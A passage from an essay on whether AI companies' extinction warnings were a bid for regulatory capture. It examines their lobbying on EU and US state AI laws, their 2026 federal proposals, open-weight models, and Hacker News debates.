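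It is less clear what extinction talk displaced in government policy. The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and only one with matters such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, is evidence against the critics, because it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that hypothetical harms were drawing away money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

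Funders did not obviously abandon work on present harms either. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million to address AI's current harms. But grants take months to arrange, and nobody knows what these groups would have received without the Statement.

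Fortune (2023) reported the distraction objection on the day the Statement came out, along with the worry about fake news before an election. The Columbia Journalism Review later quoted a tweet in which the linguist Emily Bender compared the warning to shouting "Look a monster!" to hide data theft and energy use. The Statement gave reporters an occasion to write about present harms, at least for a week or two, but coverage as a whole might still have tilted towards extinction.

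More recently, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They see this as a practical problem because they want more public engagement with AI governance. Their argument also makes it less plausible that extinction warnings crowd out present harms in the public's attention, though such warnings could still occupy a few hundred officials.

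The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, has since made a related complaint about the promise of imminent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In a report from 2025 or later, it says this promise is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society. The report mainly criticizes the claim that such systems are inevitable and essential to American prosperity and dominance. A legislator who believes this claim has a reason to delay rules on present harms, even if they don't worry about extinction.

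## Whether the companies' later conduct fits the suspicion

If the companies whose leaders signed the Statement were seeking regulatory capture, we would expect them to support rules that burden rivals more than themselves and to oppose open-weight models. Their conduct should also be tested against two other explanations. The leaders may sincerely fear AI, or the companies may resist rules that cost them money, as most companies do, whatever their leaders say in public.

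| Proposed rule | If the aim is capture | If the concern is sincere | If it is ordinary resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for the largest developers only | Little reason to support it | Support | Oppose |
| Duties that also reach small developers | Support | Support if small developers can build dangerous models | Oppose |
| Limits on open-weight models | Support | Support once the models are dangerous enough | Oppose if the company releases such models |

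As with the call for licences, we can infer little about a company's motives from its support for limits on small developers or open-weight models. Its reaction to rules that exempt every small developer is more informative, because such rules don't protect it from startups.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Three weeks after the Statement, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described documents Time had obtained from the European Commission. In 2022 OpenAI had repeatedly argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk" under the EU's planned AI Act, a label that carried strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a paper that September, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output people could mistake for human work. It wanted exemptions for some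 uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave developers of the most powerful models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up OpenAI's paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

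Most of this looks like ordinary resistance to regulation, because the lighter duties would have helped OpenAI's competitors too. OpenAI's argument about who should carry the strictest duties fits regulatory capture better. It sided with Microsoft and Google, which had argued that those duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, rather than on the often larger companies that build general-purpose models. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 could then have carried duties that OpenAI avoided.

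OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman asked senators for licences, so the paper can't show that he went back on that request. But it suggests that OpenAI was less enthusiastic about regulation when lawmakers were considering a detailed law.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic objected to an early version, got amendments, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

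The companies' response to California's SB 1047 doesn't fit the capture theory well. In 2023 OpenAI had asked for rules above a threshold. SB 1047 proposed such rules and would have spared nearly every startup, but OpenAI replied that regulation should be left to the federal government. A defender of the theory could fairly say that the bill was the wrong kind of rule, because it exposed the leading companies to lawsuits without making newcomers apply for permission. But a company resisting regulation in the ordinary way would also oppose an expensive rule. Meta had a further reason to object to the shutdown requirement, because it released its models openly. Anthropic bargained and then gave lukewarm support, which looks like sincere concern mixed with some ordinary resistance.

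SB 53, a milder bill that Newsom signed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and Google did not endorse it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither of the hypothetical startups from earlier, with budgets of $10 million and $50 million, would have to comply. If compliance cost $5 million, a company that had just crossed the threshold and spent $500 million a year would pay 1% of its budget, four times the share paid by the company with a $2 billion budget.

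According to Lawfare, startups dispute that revenue thresholds free them from higher compliance costs. They may be right if, for example, large customers start asking every supplier for the same paperwork, but this paperwork is a much smaller barrier than a licence.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that match industry practice became law. A company that already publishes its safety procedures loses little when a state requires it to, so Anthropic gave up fairly little by supporting these laws. OpenAI and Meta would have given up just as little by supporting SB 53, but they lobbied against it.

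Campaign money followed a similar pattern. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta funded groups of its own. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and would lose money if licences shut them out, so it has little reason to ally with anyone trying to do that.

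### Companies that played the danger down

At the end of 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely asked why so few leaders of large technology companies talked about extinction if such talk served their companies. He found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology company to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was one of the few executives at these firms to sign the Statement.

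Lovely's survey is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the suspicion of OpenAI, the company Hacker News users mostly had in mind. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who can pay and Meta was giving models away, so licensing could have hurt both companies.

His findings about Altman are more relevant. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI didn't exist yet, so this warning, unlike Altman's warnings from 2023, can't be explained as an attempt to protect the company. By November 2023 Altman was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs.

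If Altman was using fear to win a licensing rule, he stopped before he got one. A reader of Lovely's essay suggested another cynical explanation, that Altman talked up the danger to attract funding and support for OpenAI, then played it down when that became more profitable. The record since 2023 fits this explanation better than regulatory capture, though the 2015 post suggests that at least some of the fear was real.

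### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

By June 2026 both companies had published plans for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

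That is very different from the agency Altman described to senators in 2023, which could have revoked licences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out how to override state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of its plan depends on. Replacing several state laws with one federal law that cannot stop a release would suit almost any large developer, but it would do little to keep startups out.

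Eight days later, Anthropic's Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but that transparency was no longer enough.

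The essay leaves out an exemption that matters a great deal to the capture theory. The framework released with the essay (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", though WIRED thought a handful might.

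Those few would be the best-funded newcomers, so they would be the most likely to take customers from Anthropic. But the spending criterion also makes sense on safety grounds, because a company can train a dangerous model before it earns much. Anthropic also wants Congress not to override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework. On the whole, Anthropic's plan is more consistent with sincere concern than OpenAI's is.

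Chip exports are a better example for the critics. Both companies want strong US export controls, which make it harder for Chinese rivals to train models and put very little burden on American AI developers. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. National security and commercial advantage are both plausible reasons for supporting these policies.

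On 12 June, days after Amodei asked for a power to block releases, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the government cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in one of the models, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The models became available again on 1 July.

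Anthropic had evidently not captured the Commerce Department, though that doesn't show that it never tried. In its framework, it had asked for an independent evaluation and a fast route to court, so its protest was at least consistent with what it had proposed, even if it might look like ordinary resistance from a company that liked regulation until the rules applied to it.

### Open-weight models

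The capture theory's other prediction, hostility to open-weight models, was tested directly in July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter defending such models that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed. The signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator, which runs Hacker News, warned that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure. They also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output.

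OpenAI's late signature is only weak evidence against rvz's 2023 accusation that the company wanted governments to wipe out open-source models. Signing required almost nothing of OpenAI, and by then refusing would have set it apart from much of the industry.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply three days after the letter's date, it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it warned of their misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". A crackdown would make it harder for rivals to copy Claude cheaply, and also harder to copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards, so this position fits regulatory capture and sincere concern about equally well.

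The two June plans differ in their wording on model weights, though neither company drew attention to this. OpenAI would require developers to secure "unreleased" weights, which leaves them free to publish a model. Anthropic would require a security programme for model weights without limiting it to unreleased ones. It would also let an agency, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use, which isn't possible for published ones. A large developer that wanted to publish its best model could reasonably worry about how a regulator would read those clauses, although Anthropic doesn't propose a ban on publishing.

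### How capture could happen anyway

A sincere campaign can still end in regulatory capture. Economists illustrate this with Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists campaign for moral reasons to close liquor shops on Sundays, and the bootleggers, who hardly need to say anything in public, profit because their legal competitors are shut. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this view, the sincerity of the professors who signed the Statement does not prevent capture, and may even make the campaign more useful to companies.

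Howard, one of the critics who wrote the fast.ai essay, described how this might happen in AI. His July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore, he argued, push developers to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a restricted service. The companies can then use the full model to build better ones and extend their lead. If newcomers also need a licence, he added, the licensing board decides who may build the most powerful technology in the world, and every company has a reason to influence it.

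The state laws passed since then avoid most of this, because they create no licensing board and exempt small companies. Amodei's plan comes closer to licensing, since a power to block releases works much like a licence for the companies it covers. Someone would also have to write the tests, and most experts in testing frontier models work for the companies that build them. A test could unintentionally favour methods that Anthropic already uses. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for this kind of capture and criticises several proposals for preventing it.

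Researchers who study industry influence often worry instead that companies will bring about missing, weak or lopsided regulation. This was the main fear among the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), 15 of whom said companies influence policy through agenda-setting. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. That figure depends on what journalists chose to report and on a broad definition of capture, under which public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people.

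By that definition, OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels and the campaign against SB 1047 could well count as capture. But the Hacker News users who alleged capture in 2023 were predicting heavy rules that the leading companies would welcome, which is nearly the opposite.

### The same argument on Hacker News in 2026

Hacker News users repeated that prediction in June 2026. SilverElfin called OpenAI's plan "a blueprint for regulatory capture" and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had no moats and could create them only through fear and control. SilverElfin objected to mandatory evaluations and a stronger CAISI, but didn't mention that CAISI couldn't block a release under the plan. The surviving copy of the thread about the plan has only four comments, one hidden after users flagged it, and nobody defended OpenAI.

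The thread about Amodei's essay was much longer. thewebguyd quoted his sentence about a compute threshold and concluded that Anthropic wanted to make testing too expensive for any open-source model. The accompanying framework would exempt nearly all such projects, but someone who read only the essay would not have known that. ed_balls posted the title of the leaked Google memo from 2023.

FergusArgyll asked how this could be regulatory capture, since a new lab with enough money to compete at the frontier could easily afford the tests. thayne gave three answers: the cost of competing might fall, the rules could stop a rival from publishing its weights, and Amodei would want to help design tests that Anthropic's models could pass more easily. The revenue and spending thresholds mostly address the first point. The other two are harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's framework doesn't specify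 how its security rules would apply to published weights, and it calls for independent evaluators without specifying who would design the tests.

Other users objected to the suspicion itself. TobyTheCamel accepted that the head of a company about to go public had reasons to exaggerate, but found it "awfully binary" to disregard everything he said because of that. patcon compared the critics to people who might have accused Oppenheimer of opposing nuclear proliferation to keep the profits for himself. The thread doesn't show how many readers agreed with them. Users flagged one comment that accused Anthropic of wanting to block competitors, even though the comment had a positive score, and a moderator reversed the flags.

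A third thread followed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July. In it, employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its motive can be read either way, as with the limit on yearly progress that it suggested in 2023.

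One user in that thread thought the signatories had a simpler motive, the "life changing money" they could make if their companies went public before the boom ended. Another said that anyone serious about slowing down should resign. Someone replied that some people had already resigned or turned down such jobs, and that slowing the industry required collective action. A user with friends at AI labs complained of "lazy, shallow dismissals" and wanted to discuss which agreements governments could enforce.

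Some of the discussion was more concrete than foadm's thread three years earlier. Users argued at length about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. One pointed out that knowledge is rarely the main obstacle, because laboratory work needs equipment and skill, and a mistake with a lethal pathogen can kill the person handling it. Another replied that the more likely danger was an expert using AI to do work that previously took a team.
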